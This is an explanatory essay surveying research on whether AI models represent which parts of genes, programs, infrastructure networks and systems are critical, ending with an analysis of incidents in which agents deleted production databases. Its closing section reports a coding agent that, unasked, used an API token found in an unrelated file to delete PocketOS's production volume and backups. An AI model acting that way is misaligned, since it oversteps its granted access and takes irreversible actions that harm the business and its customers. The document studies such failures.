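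*Do Perturbation Predictors Learn Gene Interactions?* (Gao, October 2026) returned to unseen pairs with eight methods and a second dataset. No neural network consistently beat the additive rule across both datasets and both ways of measuring error. One, CPA, beat it on 29 of 44 pairs in the newer dataset but on only 11 of 75 tests in the older one. Ridge regression, a simple linear method, had the lowest average error on both datasets. Interactions made up 68% of the total effect in the older dataset, so weak interactions can't explain these results.

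GEARS, a network that receives a graph of which genes tend to be active together, performed worst. In 119 tests, it never beat the additive rule on average error across all genes. Gao found that both its predicted interactions and its errors were largest for genes with many links in the graph. Although the links were real, removing the graph cut the average error from 0.0336 to 0.0228, compared with 0.0142 for the additive rule.

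## Data flow and program state in code models

The text of a program determines which of its parts depend on which, so finding the links in software takes far less work than finding them in a cell. Analysis tools extract them automatically, and researchers use the results as labels for probes. As with genes, though, a link doesn't reveal what happens when a part goes. This short Python function adds up a customer's prices, gives members a discount, prints the number of items and returns the amount to charge:

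```
1  def charge(prices, member):
2      count = len(prices)
3      total = sum(prices)
4      if member: total = discount(total)
5      print(count)
6      return total
```

A line has a data dependence on another line if it uses a value that the other line set. *Wherefore Art Thou?* (2026), a paper about a debugging tool, defines data dependence by whether changing one value *may* affect the other. Line 5 has a data dependence on line 2, and line 6 has one on lines 3 and 4. Control dependence concerns whether code runs. The discount in line 4 has a control dependence on `member` because it runs only if `member` is true. The call graph records which functions call each other. Since `charge` calls `discount`, breaking `discount` also breaks `charge` for members.

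Let F be the share of calls that return the right amount, and suppose 30% of calls are for members.

| Deleted | Result | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Line 2 | Line 5 crashes because `count` doesn't exist | 1 |
| Line 3 | The function crashes because `total` doesn't exist | 1 |
| Line 4 | Members pay full price | 0.3 |
| Line 5 | The amount stays the same | 0 |
| Line 6 | The function returns nothing | 1 |
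| Lines 2 and 5 | The amount stays the same | 0 |

Line 5 is the only line that is safe to delete by itself. The amount doesn't depend on line 2, but deleting line 2 alone crashes the function. Deleting it together with line 5 is harmless, so losing both lines does less damage than losing line 2 alone. The reverse is true of the shop's two web servers. An agent that cleans up code should delete whatever uses a value before it deletes the value.

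Code can also have redundant parts, like the web servers. Suppose line 3 appears twice in a row. The second copy overwrites the first, so in the dependence graph the rest of the function depends on the second copy and nothing depends on the first. But the second copy can be deleted as safely as the first, because the remaining copy does the same thing. The function crashes only if both are deleted. A probe that recovered every dependence in the original program would still wrongly identify the second copy as essential.

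### Finding dependences in hidden states

Early studies tested whether probes could recover the links. In *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022) took pairs of code fragments from Java and C/C++ programs and trained a small neural network to predict from a model's hidden states whether the two were linked. They tested data dependence, control dependence and control flow, which records which statement can run right after another. They scored the predictions with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. CodeBERT, which learned by filling in missing words, scored above 0.6 on both kinds of dependence, although its training included no data-flow information. The models did worst on control flow. A later revision of the paper added three larger models, which had no clear advantage.

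Two statements with a data dependence usually mention the same variable, so a classifier that checks only for shared names might also do well. Ma and colleagues' attention analysis suggests that control dependence is harder to find. In StarCoder, one of the larger models, 1,253 of 1,920 attention heads gave significantly more weight to tokens linked by data dependence in Java programs, but none did so for control dependence.

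Another of their tasks comes closer to finding lines that someone could delete. The classifier predicts whether a fragment belongs to the dependence graph at all, and the paper's example of one that doesn't is a `printf` line. But a line can belong to the graph without being necessary. In `charge`, lines 2 and 5 are both in the data dependence graph because one uses the other's value, even though the amount depends on neither.

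Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, looked for relations that code models miss. They used 3,000 Python programs and models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They sorted the hidden states of variable pairs into clusters and gave each new pair the label of its nearest cluster, without training a classifier. Across eight models, this method correctly labeled 84–94% of the pairs in which one variable's value came from the other, but only 57–71% of the unrelated pairs.

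The errors on unrelated pairs matter because most pairs of variables in a program are unrelated. If one pair in 20 were linked, only about 15% of the links the method reported would be real, even at the best of these rates. Anyone who used the method to decide what was safe to delete would keep a lot of useless code.

Anand and colleagues also found that attention connected keywords with keywords and names with names, but mostly failed to connect an `if` with the variable it tests, which is the connection control dependence relies on. They suggested that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. That now looks too pessimistic, since much stronger coding models still use the same basic design.

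Some of the same researchers also applied their clustering method to state space models, which have no attention and combine tokens through learned filters that run along the text. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2026) compared one such model, CodeSSM, with RoCoder, a transformer of similar size trained on the same amount of data. After pretraining, CodeSSM represented both syntax and data flow better, especially in its deeper layers. Although it was pretrained on only 256 tokens at a time, it still represented data flow in programs of up to 8,000 tokens, in which some linked variables were more than 1,000 tokens apart.

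Further training on type inference (predicting whether a variable holds a number, a piece of text or something else) made CodeSSM lose some of these relations, while the same training made RoCoder better at short-range syntax. As CodeSSM lost them, its early filters shifted towards short-range patterns. Giving each layer eight filters in each direction instead of one raised its type inference score from 59.2 to 61.2 and a code search score from 25.3 to 31.3. Because further training can erase information about dependencies, a probe result on criticality from a base model may not hold for an agent that a company builds on it.

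### What a variable is for

A data dependence shows that one value feeds into another, but not what role the variable plays. Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) probed language models for this information in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, using eleven roles from research on how people understand programs. For example, a gatherer accumulates values, and a most-wanted holder keeps the best value so far. To recognize a role, a model has to relate several updates, since adding 1 in a loop looks much like adding the next price.

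Vasson and colleagues used probes to distinguish variables that had a role from similar variables that didn't. Across five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters, the average AUC was between 0.906 and 0.913. They then tested the probes on 1,698 pairs of programs in which an edit had removed the variable's role. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81–88% of pairs. A classifier that used only the text of the code scored 75%, and one that used only the variable's name scored 50% because the edit hadn't changed the name.

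With a threshold fixed in advance, however, the probes still assigned the role to 68–71% of the edited variables. A monitor that compares two versions of a program could use such a probe, but one that judges a single program would usually miss that a variable had lost its role. A criticality probe could have the same problem after an agent deletes a backup, because the description of the system would barely change.

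The probes' accuracy also depended on where they read the state. At one of the layers tested, they ranked the edited pairs at close to chance (50–59%) when reading at the variable's name, but reached 79–92% at the end of the statement. A variable's name often comes before the expression that determines its value.

Steering with role directions was less successful. It often changed the roles of variables in the programs the models wrote, but it also broke many of them. When Vasson and colleagues counted only the changes in programs that passed their tests, the role directions had no clear overall advantage over random ones.

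A component's distance from the output is one possible proxy for its importance. In *LLMs Think with DAGs*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2026) probed for this distance in problems where some statements follow from others. Their depth probe estimates how many steps lie between a statement and the final answer, and other probes predict which statements are directly linked. On logic problems, probes on Qwen3-14B clearly beat three controls: the statement without its context, word counts, and shuffled labels. They also built graphs of the links between statements for math and programming problems.

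Zhong and colleagues then steered a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, towards the correct graph while it worked on logic problems. On problems it had originally answered wrongly, correct answers rose from 47 to 73 out of 363 attempts. On problems it had answered correctly, they barely changed, from 332 to 334. This suggests that the graph affects reasoning, although the steering may also have given the model information it lacked. A graph of one proof also doesn't show whether a premise is critical, because there may be another proof of the same conclusion that doesn't need it.

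### Following values through a program

Patching experiments show how a network carries a value from one line to the next. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) studied a transformer trained on chains of assignments such as a = 8, b = a, c = b, followed by a question about c. Swapping hidden states between paired programs changed the answer mainly when the swap was at the question or at the right-hand side of an assignment in the chain, so the network was following the data dependencies. Earlier in training, it had learned shortcuts based on particular lines. The general mechanism formed on top of these shortcuts and overrode them only when necessary.

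*Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs* (2026) uses ablation instead. It replaces the output of each attention head or feed-forward block with its average, then ranks the parts by how much this hurts the model's handling of Rust, C# or PHP syntax. Like other methods that test one part at a time, it can miss parts that back each other up.

Names and comments can mislead models about what code does. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, wrote 45 short Python functions and made two altered versions of each, one with a name or comment that no longer matched the code (such as "odd" in place of "even") and one with the code changed but the words left alone. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters predicted the output. Accuracy was 39.7 percentage points lower on average when the words and the code disagreed, and many of the wrong answers matched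 the misleading words. The drop is partly due to how the functions were chosen, because each pair had to confuse at least one of the models.

Patching confirmed that the altered word or code drove the answer. Copying its early-layer hidden state from the other version was typically enough to shift the model's preference fully to the other answer. In the middle layers, the information was in a few later tokens, and in the late layers it was in the last token. A function called `backup_orders` that doesn't back anything up would test whether a model judges criticality from the code or from a stock association with the name.

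Even when the hidden states contain the right answer, the model may not be able to use it yet. In *From Brewing into Resolution*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 24,300 short Python programs from six families, all with single-digit answers. At every layer, they used a linear probe to test whether the answer could be read from the last token's hidden state. They also copied that state into a prompt that contained the question but not the code, and let the model's remaining layers finish the computation. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which has 28 layers, the probe could read the answer an average of 10.7 layers before the model could produce it from the copied state.

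When the depth of function calls rose from one to three, the share of programs in which the model reached a usable answer and kept it fell from 61.1% to 2.5%, though the probe could still read the answer about as early. Across the six families, the model never reached a usable answer for some programs even though the probe had found it. Copying the early hidden state into the last few layers fixed 22–38% of these cases, so at least some of the information was already present. Real software often has much deeper call chains. However, the model had to answer immediately, and writing out the steps would probably help a lot.

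Chen and colleagues also compared loops with the same computations written out line by line. They copied the outputs of two late feed-forward blocks from the loop run into the written-out run. This closed 82.6% of the gap in the score for the correct answer, but fixed 13 of 70 wrong answers. Copying outputs from a random program closed 29.5% of the gap and fixed none. An internal change can therefore close most of the gap in the correct answer's score without changing the model's output.

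### A login that locks after three failures

A system's state changes as an agent works, unlike the fixed text of a program. An August 2026 experiment tested whether Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, tracks a state that the text never mentions. The model processed about 4,000 artificial agent sessions governed by the rules of a login system. Reading is always allowed, but writing requires a login. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, and logging out resets the failure count. A session is always in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or in violation of a rule.

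A linear probe read the correct state 88.6% of the time. Always choosing the most common state would be right 20% of the time, and a classifier that used only the text reached 76.9%. In the hardest cases, the same events could lead to different states depending on their order. For example, logging in and then out leaves a different state from logging out and then in. No method that ignores order could score above 60.4% on these cases, but the probe scored 80.8%. This is good evidence that the model tracked the order of events, not just which events had occurred.

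Two further controls made the result more convincing. The probe did much worse on a copy of the model with random weights. Probes trained to predict arbitrary labels based on the wording showed that early layers scored well partly because the probe could memorize the templates. The main results therefore come from layer 18, although accuracy was highest at layer 4.

The probe could not reliably distinguish two failed logins from a locked account. The third failed login produces the same error message as the first two, so only the count separates these states. When order mattered, the probe's accuracy in telling them apart was 50.8%, no better than chance. No other layer gave meaningfully better accuracy. Stating the rules at the start of the session raised it only to 56%.

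Right after the second failure, the probe classified the state correctly 82% of the time. This fell to 34% after two to four uneventful turns and to 10% after five to eight, mostly because the probe misclassified the account as locked. For accounts that were locked, accuracy rose over time from 59% to as much as 96%.

The experimenters tested whether the model gradually comes to believe the account is locked by training two new probes on separate halves of the data. If the model held a stable but wrong count, both probes should have found it. They agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe had got wrong, which suggests that there was no clear count to read. However, pure guessing wouldn't produce a steady drift. Perhaps long quiet stretches were more common after lockouts in the training sessions, and the probes learned to use that cue.

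The experiment covers one small model, which read the sessions but didn't act in them. Transformers can learn to count, as Jiang's bracket networks did, but this model doesn't seem to have kept the count in a form a linear probe could decode.

### One replica left

Redundancy creates the same counting problem. Suppose a service needs at least m working copies of a database and r copies remain. The loss from deleting one more is

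- 0 if r > m
- 1 if r = m

With three copies and m = 1, an agent can delete two without loss, but deleting the last one stops the service. The command and the confirmation message may look the same each time, just as the login error does. A model that represents what a replica is, and even which replicas the agent has deleted, still has to compute how many are left and compare that number with m.

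The minimum number of copies a system needs isn't always one. Some databases accept new data only while a majority of their copies are running, so a group of five can lose two copies but not three. The number of running copies can also rise, as when someone adds one. A test of criticality should include pairs of sessions with the same kinds of events but different numbers of remaining copies, because a probe that recognizes only the word "replica" would give the last copy the same score as a spare.

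In practice, an agent doesn't need to keep track of how many copies remain, because it can list them before it deletes one. But a model will check without being told to only if it already represents the number as important.

### Changes that spread through a repository

Developers editing a large program face a related problem, called change impact analysis, of finding which other parts they have to update as a result. For example, if a fix changes the order in which a method sorts its results, code that relied on the old order has to change too. In *Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026), Stengg, Macho and Pinzger built a benchmark from 263 commits (saved sets of changes) in 22 Java projects. Reviewers labeled 1,931 changed methods, fields and classes as part of the original fix, a consequence of it, or unrelated.

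Their best system first uses conventional program analysis to list code linked to the fix. Three agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash then remove false alarms and add missing items. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 29.1% when names had to match exactly and 33.3% with looser matching. RIPPLE, an earlier system based on GPT-4o, had a reported F1 score of 25.0% with looser matching, though on a different set of commits.

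Models did even worse without this help. *A Dataset and Preliminary Study of Using GPT-5 for Code-change Impact Analysis* (2025), earlier work by Stengg and others, tested GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini on 40 commits. Both had a median F1 of 0. The basic prompt gave the names of the changed items and a link to the repository, so the low scores may be due to the prompt as much as the models. Adding the code changes to the prompt helped on some commits but left the median at 0. All of these models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

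General coding benchmarks vary a lot in how much they test the effects of a change across files. *SWE-bench* gives agents real programming problems to fix. *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization* (2026) calculated that 85.6% of the 731 public tasks in the Pro version require changes to at least two files, compared with 14.2% of tasks in the Verified version. A high score on Verified is therefore weak evidence that a model can trace these effects through a repository.

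These benchmarks measure dependency more than criticality. A function that formats dates might have 50 callers that all need an edit if its name changes, yet the program might work nearly as well without it. Stengg and colleagues also left out commits in which the fix had no consequences elsewhere, so their benchmark doesn't test whether a model can recognize that a change is completely safe.

No published study appears to have trained a probe for the criticality of a file, function or package. Researchers could easily get labels by deleting each function from a copy of a repository, running the project's tests, and recording the share that fail. Deleting functions in pairs could also show which ones back each other up. The probe would have to beat baselines that use only the function's name or its number of callers. The most useful examples would be functions that have many callers but can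 be deleted without any test failing, and functions that have one caller but make every test fail when deleted. Tests cover only what developers thought to check, so a function could be critical even if deleting it causes no failures.

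## Hubs and failure chains in networks

Engineers use a model of a power grid to calculate the consequences of losing each substation, because they can't switch off the substations of a live grid one by one the way biologists switch off genes. Their methods give a good idea of what a language model would have to represent, and of how much a list of the network's links leaves out.

### How engineers find critical assets

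A dependency graph for infrastructure has an arrow from each asset to every asset it supplies. Suppose a substation powers a town's pumping station and phone exchange, the hospital needs both water and phones, and a clinic needs the hospital's laboratory:

```
substation → pumping station → hospital → clinic
substation → phone exchange  → hospital
```

If the substation fails, the pumping station and the phone exchange stop, then the hospital, then the clinic.

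| Asset | Links | Others it brings down | Others that can bring it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substation | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Pumping station | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Phone exchange | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Clinic | 1 | 0 | 4 |

In *Identification of Critical Infrastructure via PageRank*, Kay, Lu and colleagues call an asset important if its failure tends to cause many others to fail, and vulnerable if it is likely to fail when others do. The substation is the town's most important asset and the clinic its most vulnerable. Importance is close to criticality, while vulnerability describes how other failures affect an asset.

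They estimate both vulnerability and importance with PageRank, the algorithm Google built to rank web pages. PageRank scores each node by how often a random walk along the arrows reaches it, so vulnerable assets score high. Running it with the arrows reversed gives importance. Their "criticality score" is the average of the two. In the town, the hospital scores highest, and the substation and the clinic score about the same, although losing the clinic harms nothing else. A model could therefore predict the score well and still be wrong about what removing an asset would do.

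Kay and colleagues tested the score on a network of 1.9 million US assets with 21 million links by simulating how random failures spread. Protecting 2% of the assets, chosen for their high scores, prevented far more failures than protecting a random 2%. However, the simulation spread failures along the same links that determine the score, with the same probability for every link. Real links differ, as Kay and colleagues acknowledge. A hospital may have a backup generator, and a school can open without the local news station. If the town's hospital had radios, it could do without the phone exchange, but the network would still have an arrow between them.

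Power engineers also have a rule for the whole network, known as N-1. A grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, must keep working within its limits after the loss of any one of them. Let F be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The rule then requires

C({i}) = 0 for every element i

A grid that meets the rule has no single critical element, so the remaining risk is joint criticality, in which the grid fails if several elements are lost together. A probe that scored each line separately would have no critical line to detect. But once one line is out, another may become critical until operators redirect the flow of power.

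N-k extends the analysis to k simultaneous losses, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly with k. A standard test grid with 186 lines has 17,205 pairs of lines and about 1.06 million triples. Work such as *Scalable and Reliable State-Aware Inference of High-Impact N-k Contingencies* (2026) therefore tries to identify the most damaging combinations.

*GridMind* (2025) lets language models run the single-loss check by connecting them to a program that recalculates the power flow after each loss. Most of the models named the same five critical lines and the same worst overload, 137% of capacity. Because the program did the calculation, we can infer little from their agreement about what the models represent.

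### Do models rebuild the links?

Without such a tool, a model has to work from the links in the text, often a list of pairs such as (0,1) (0,3) (2,3). *SLASH the Sink* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies attention to these lists in Llama and Qwen models. In some middle-layer heads, the tokens of each pair attended to earlier tokens from pairs with the same starting node. This made a sawtooth pattern that matched the true grouping of the links.

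The pattern was faint because most of the attention went to the first token, which acted as an attention sink. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, and models tend to put a large share on the first token even when it carries little information.

Liu and colleagues corrected this without retraining. If the first token's weight is λ, they reduce it to γλ, with γ below 1, and multiply all other weights by

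(1 − γλ) / (1 − λ)

so that the total is still 1. With λ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5, the other tokens' share triples from 20% to 60%. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy at deciding whether a graph contains a cycle rose from 39.5% to 90.5%, and at deciding whether two nodes are connected from 53.7% to 85.8%. Average accuracy over nine graph tasks rose in all five general-purpose models.

These gains are large, but they don't show that the models follow chains of links. The sawtooth groups links by where they start. In the town, it would group the substation's links to the pumping station and the phone exchange. A failure can also spread from the substation to the pumping station and then to the hospital, but the sawtooth wouldn't join those two links. Qwen3-8B still scored zero at finding shortest paths and at ordering nodes so that every arrow points forward.

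The biggest gains were on yes-or-no questions, where guessing should get about half right. A starting score of 39.5% suggests that the model often gave no usable answer, and the correction may have partly fixed that. On one two-way classification of drug molecules, the same model went from 1.8% to 85.5%, which is hard to explain otherwise. Correcting only the heads with the sawtooth pattern *lowered* Qwen3-8B's accuracy on cycles to 14.3%, while correcting every head in the same layers raised it to 90.5%.

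Probes provide better evidence that models combine links into chains. Zhong and colleagues gave the model the facts and rules of a logic problem but not the proof. They used one probe to estimate each statement's depth (its distance from the final answer) and another to estimate the number of steps between two statements. The depth probe beat all its control baselines, and in Qwen3-14B both probes worked best around layer 25 of 40. As the model wrote out its reasoning, the graph connecting the statements became easier to recover when the model went on to answer correctly, but hardly any easier when it went on to answer incorrectly.

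The results for direct links are less convincing. In the test data, 90% of the pairs one level apart were linked, compared with 11% of those two levels apart. A probe that read only depth could therefore find most of the links. Depth also wouldn't reveal which asset the town can lose, because the pumping station and the phone exchange are at the same depth whether or not the hospital has radios.

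Graph language models convert a graph into vectors, called graph tokens, and insert these among the word tokens instead of describing the graph in text. In *When Graph Tokens Sink*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied two such models, LLaGA and TEA-GLM, on networks of scientific papers that cite one another. Some graph tokens had extremely large values in their hidden states but carried little information. In LLaGA, the two tokens with the largest values were always padding, which only fills empty slots.

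On one network, Cora, removing these two tokens lowered LLaGA's accuracy at classifying papers from 88.4% to 88.0%. Removing two other tokens at random lowered it to 80.5%, so some graph tokens do matter. But a token for a neighboring paper also describes what that paper is about, so this drop doesn't show that the model uses the links. When the researchers translated TEA-GLM's graph tokens into the nearest words, they mostly got word fragments and generic terms such as "paper", and little about the shape of the network. A model can often tell a paper's topic from its text, so it can often do these tasks without representing how the network is connected.

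### Finding the nodes that matter

A model could have the links and still be unable to identify the important nodes. In *Surface Cues Over Structure*, Roy and Saifuddin (2026) tested this on brain scans of 768 people. For each person, they listed the 667 strongest links among 116 brain regions and asked six models for the 20 regions with the most links. They counted an answer as correct if it included at least 12 of the true 20.

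GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded for 77.2% of the people and DeepSeek-V4-Flash for 40.0%. Llama-3.1-8B never succeeded, and for 67.7% of the people it named regions that aren't in the data. The other three models scored between 1.2% and 15.2%. So some models can count links across a long list, though a fixed list of the regions that are usually hubs would be a useful baseline. The brain may also be able to lose a region with many links, just as the web shop could lose either of its well-connected web servers.

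Roy and Saifuddin then tested whether models use this structure by asking them to decide from the links whether a person has attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A model might rely on region names instead of the links, since the medical literature connects certain regions with ADHD, so they compared numbered regions with two ways of showing the names. With numbers, Qwen3-14B identified 43.7% of the people with ADHD. This rose to 80.4% with the names in a separate list, but the share of healthy people it classified correctly fell from 58.2% to 18.6%. The names changed how readily the model diagnosed ADHD, but not how well it told the two groups apart. Answering "no ADHD" every time would be right for 63.5% of the people, and no model did meaningfully better.

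In another experiment, researchers gave the models a list of a person's 20 brain hubs and replaced five or ten of them with regions that weren't hubs. Replacing ten didn't consistently change more diagnoses than replacing five. Changes aimed at brain networks implicated in ADHD had a significantly different effect from random changes in only 5 of 36 comparisons.

GPT-5.6-Luna could therefore find the hubs without making a useful diagnosis from the links. This is only weak evidence that it can't use structure, because the links may contain little information about ADHD. The same kind of replacement would be a fairer test in a supply network, where a program can calculate exactly what each loss would do.

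Models have done better when the task was to break a network apart. *Bridging Visualization and Optimization* (2025) gave drawings of networks to multimodal models, which accept images as well as text, and asked which nodes to remove to shrink the largest connected piece. The models' choices broke up the networks faster than traditional rules did, and they weren't simply the nodes with the most links. One network, of a karate club, is a well-known textbook example, so the models may have encountered it in training. On larger networks, their choices varied more from one attempt to the next.

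The closest test of single points of failure is in *Language-encoded network topology enables large language models to reason about complex networks* (Utsha, Mostafa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked two 8-billion-parameter models about cut nodes, whose removal splits a network into separate pieces. On four dense networks, the models answered only 41–49% of these questions correctly when the prompt described the links in sentences.

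The BioGlyph method first runs standard graph algorithms, then describes each node's role in words, including what happens if the node is removed. With these descriptions, accuracy rose to 89–94%. Some of the gain came from shorter prompts, since 36–43% of the sentence prompts were too long for the models. Across all question types, BioGlyph led by 11 to 17 points when both versions fit. In the yeast network, adding the consequences of removal, which the algorithms had already worked out, raised accuracy from 69% to 83%.

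Predicting how much would break was harder. Utsha and colleagues asked the two models how many proteins would lose their connection to the rest of a network if a given protein were removed. Given a list of links, the models came within two of the right number 11.7% of the time. With BioGlyph, they did so 42.5% of the time. Both models are small, so the strongest models of late 2026 might do much better.

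Identifying every cut node correctly wouldn't be enough to show which components a system cannot lose. The town's only cut node is the hospital, because removing it separates the clinic. Removing the substation from the diagram leaves the other four assets connected, but in reality losing it stops them all. In the human protein network that Utsha and colleagues studied, 11.0% of the proteins at cut nodes were essential across cancer cell lines, compared with 10.8% of the others.

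### Predicting and tracing a cascade

In a cascade, each failure changes the load on the remaining components, so knowing how they are connected isn't enough to predict the outcome. Biswas and Naeini (2026), in *Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction*, simulated 30,000 cascades on each of two test grids. Each cascade began with two failed lines, one more than the N-1 rule covers. The power from failed lines shifted to other lines, which failed if overloaded. Biswas and Naeini fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to predict from the first four steps whether a cascade would end up small, medium, large or very large.

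| Model and input | F1, 186-line grid | F1, 411-line grid |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, power flows only | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama, plus summary measures of the cascade and network | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Llama, plus a list of which lines meet | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Random forest, power flows only | 0.94 | 0.79 |

The list of links made no difference to F1, and on the smaller grid a random forest, a much simpler method, did slightly better than Llama. Llama may still be able to use links, because the grid was the same in every cascade and the model could learn the effect of each line from examples. Biswas and Naeini also limited inputs to 768 tokens, but the power flows alone would take several thousand, so much of the list may have been cut off. When they moved the model from the smaller grid to the larger one without further training on labeled examples, the list raised accuracy from 70% to 71%. In any case,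 the task was to predict the final size of a cascade, which a model can do without identifying which line will fail next.

Other tests work backwards from an outage to the failure that started it. When a customer opens a web page, the request travels from the website to the services behind it, but a failure deep in the system travels back towards the website. The service that raises the loudest alarm is often the last one affected, as the clinic would be in the town.

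Edge Delta's *Blast Radius Bench* (2026) tests this on 17 outages, most of them reconstructions of typical incidents. Edge Delta sells AI tools for diagnosing outages, and it labeled the correct answers itself. A model gets zero if it blames a service that was only affected by the failure or if it reverses cause and effect. Blaming the service with the most obvious symptoms would be wrong in all 17 cases. In the results of October 24, 2026, GPT-6 Astra led 34 models with a score of 0.726 out of 1. It fully solved the outage in 65% of attempts, and in 58% of attempts on the hard outages. Gemini 4 Argon came second with 0.688, but the margins of error are about 0.12, so the order of the top models is uncertain.

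GPT-6 Astra failed six of the outages on all three attempts and solved the other eleven every time, so its mistakes aren't random. The hard cases often involve a shared resource that the service diagram leaves out. In one, three services that don't call each other fail together because they run on the same machine, so a model that represented the diagram perfectly would still miss the cause.

*Grounded or Guessing?* (Riddell, 2026) examines how models reason about outages. Riddell gave six models the alerts from an outage and a graph of the system, so that they didn't have to search through raw data. Across 48,000 runs, Riddell sorted the mistakes into 16 types, found that some types predict whether the final answer is right, and warned that a model can name the right cause for the wrong reasons. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) reports that models diagnose outages better in simple setups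 than in elaborate hand-built agents, so a low score may partly reflect a model's tools.

### Links, hubs and what fails next

Working out the consequences of a failure from a network's links is much harder than finding its hubs. A model can find a hub just by counting how often each name appears in a list of links. Finding a single point of failure requires checking whether everything that matters can still get its supplies by another route when a component fails. Predicting what fails next also requires knowing what has already failed and, in a power grid, how much load each remaining line can take.

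No published study appears to have probed a language model's hidden states for single points of failure in a network. A small supply network would be enough for a first test. A hospital can run on substation 1 or 2, and a school on substation 3 or 4. Two power plants supply the substations in one of two ways:

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 supplies | substations 1 and 3 | substations 1 and 2 |
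| Plant 2 supplies | substations 2 and 4 | substations 3 and 4 |

In version A, the town can lose either plant. In version B, losing plant 1 closes the hospital and losing plant 2 closes the school. Both versions contain the same words equally often, every asset has the same number of links, and both plants are always two steps from the buildings they reach. A probe therefore can't use word counts, link counts or depth to tell the critical plants from the safe ones. The names should change from text to text so that a probe can't learn particular pairings.

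A probe could still distinguish the versions by how many buildings each plant reaches, since each plant reaches both buildings in version A but only one in version B. Further texts would have to vary that number separately.

A second set of texts could test what fails next by adding a sentence saying that plant 2 is already down. In version A, the system could safely lose plant 1 before, but now both buildings depend on that plant. In version B, losing plant 1 closes the hospital whether or not plant 2 is running. A probe that reads criticality from the state at the last mention of plant 1 should therefore give a much higher score after the added sentence in version A, and about the same score in version B.

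## The production databases that agents deleted

When an agent deletes something a business needs, people usually find out quickly what they have lost, but have much more trouble finding out what the model got wrong. The model may have confused one database with another, or it may have identified the database correctly and deleted it anyway, and these two errors need different remedies.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

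PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Information Age reported that the agent was Cursor, a tool from Anysphere. It was running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

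The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a version of the software where developers test changes before customers get them. It ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one part of a system uses to access another. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. To do this it needed an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to an outside service, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token for adding and removing web domains, and Crane didn't know it could also delete volumes.

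The agent then sent Railway a single command with the token and the volume's ID. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database and, according to Crane, its backups. The newest backup he could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental companies had no record of the customers arriving to pick up cars. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

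*An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that Railway later recovered the data and that Crane confirmed this on Monday. Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, differs from Crane's on two points. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full permissions. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Crane also believed that the recent backups were gone. Abdelwahab wrote that the command made them look unavailable, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site.

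The database was still critical even though it was recovered, because criticality measures the loss before any repair. The command was also a case of joint deletion. An agent that knew about the backups might have reasoned that PocketOS could restore the database from them, but deleting the volume also cut off Crane's access to the backups.

When Crane asked why it had done this, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It added, "I didn't check if the volume ID was shared across environments." It also quoted a rule against destructive commands and called deleting a database volume "the most destructive, irreversible action possible". The rule was about git, a program that tracks versions of code, and the agent extended it to cloud storage.

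### Four kinds of failure

Suppose an agent weighs a deletion by its expected harm. It would go ahead if

benefit > w × p × L × q

where p is the probability it gives to the object being the live one, L is the loss if the live one goes, q is the probability that nobody can restore it, and w is how much the agent cares about the loss compared with finishing its task. (This ignores the cost of a temporary loss, which was considerable at PocketOS.) Each factor corresponds to a kind of failure, shown here for the web shop with its database D and key store K:

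| Failure | Factor that is too low | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentified object | p | The agent deletes D because it takes it for a test copy |
| Unknown dependents | L | The agent deletes K without knowing that the gateway needs its keys |
| Too little weight | w | The agent knows that orders will stop, but deletes D to finish a cleanup |
| False belief in recovery | q | The agent deletes D and counts on a backup that doesn't exist |

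Suppose the benefit is 1 and the product should be 100. If any one of the four factors is 200 times too small, the product falls to 0.5, which is less than the benefit, and the agent deletes the database. The command is the same in all four cases, so we can't tell from it which factor was wrong. Real agents may not compute anything like this product, but the same ambiguity remains.

In the PocketOS case, the evidence suggests that the agent misidentified the volume, but most of that evidence is the agent's own account. Abdelwahab also suggests that agents may have a wrong model of how production differs from staging. If the agent mistook the volume for a staging one, it was also wrong about what depended on it, so two of the kinds of mistake overlap here. Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab explains where the agent got the volume's ID, or whether the output that contained the ID also named the environment.

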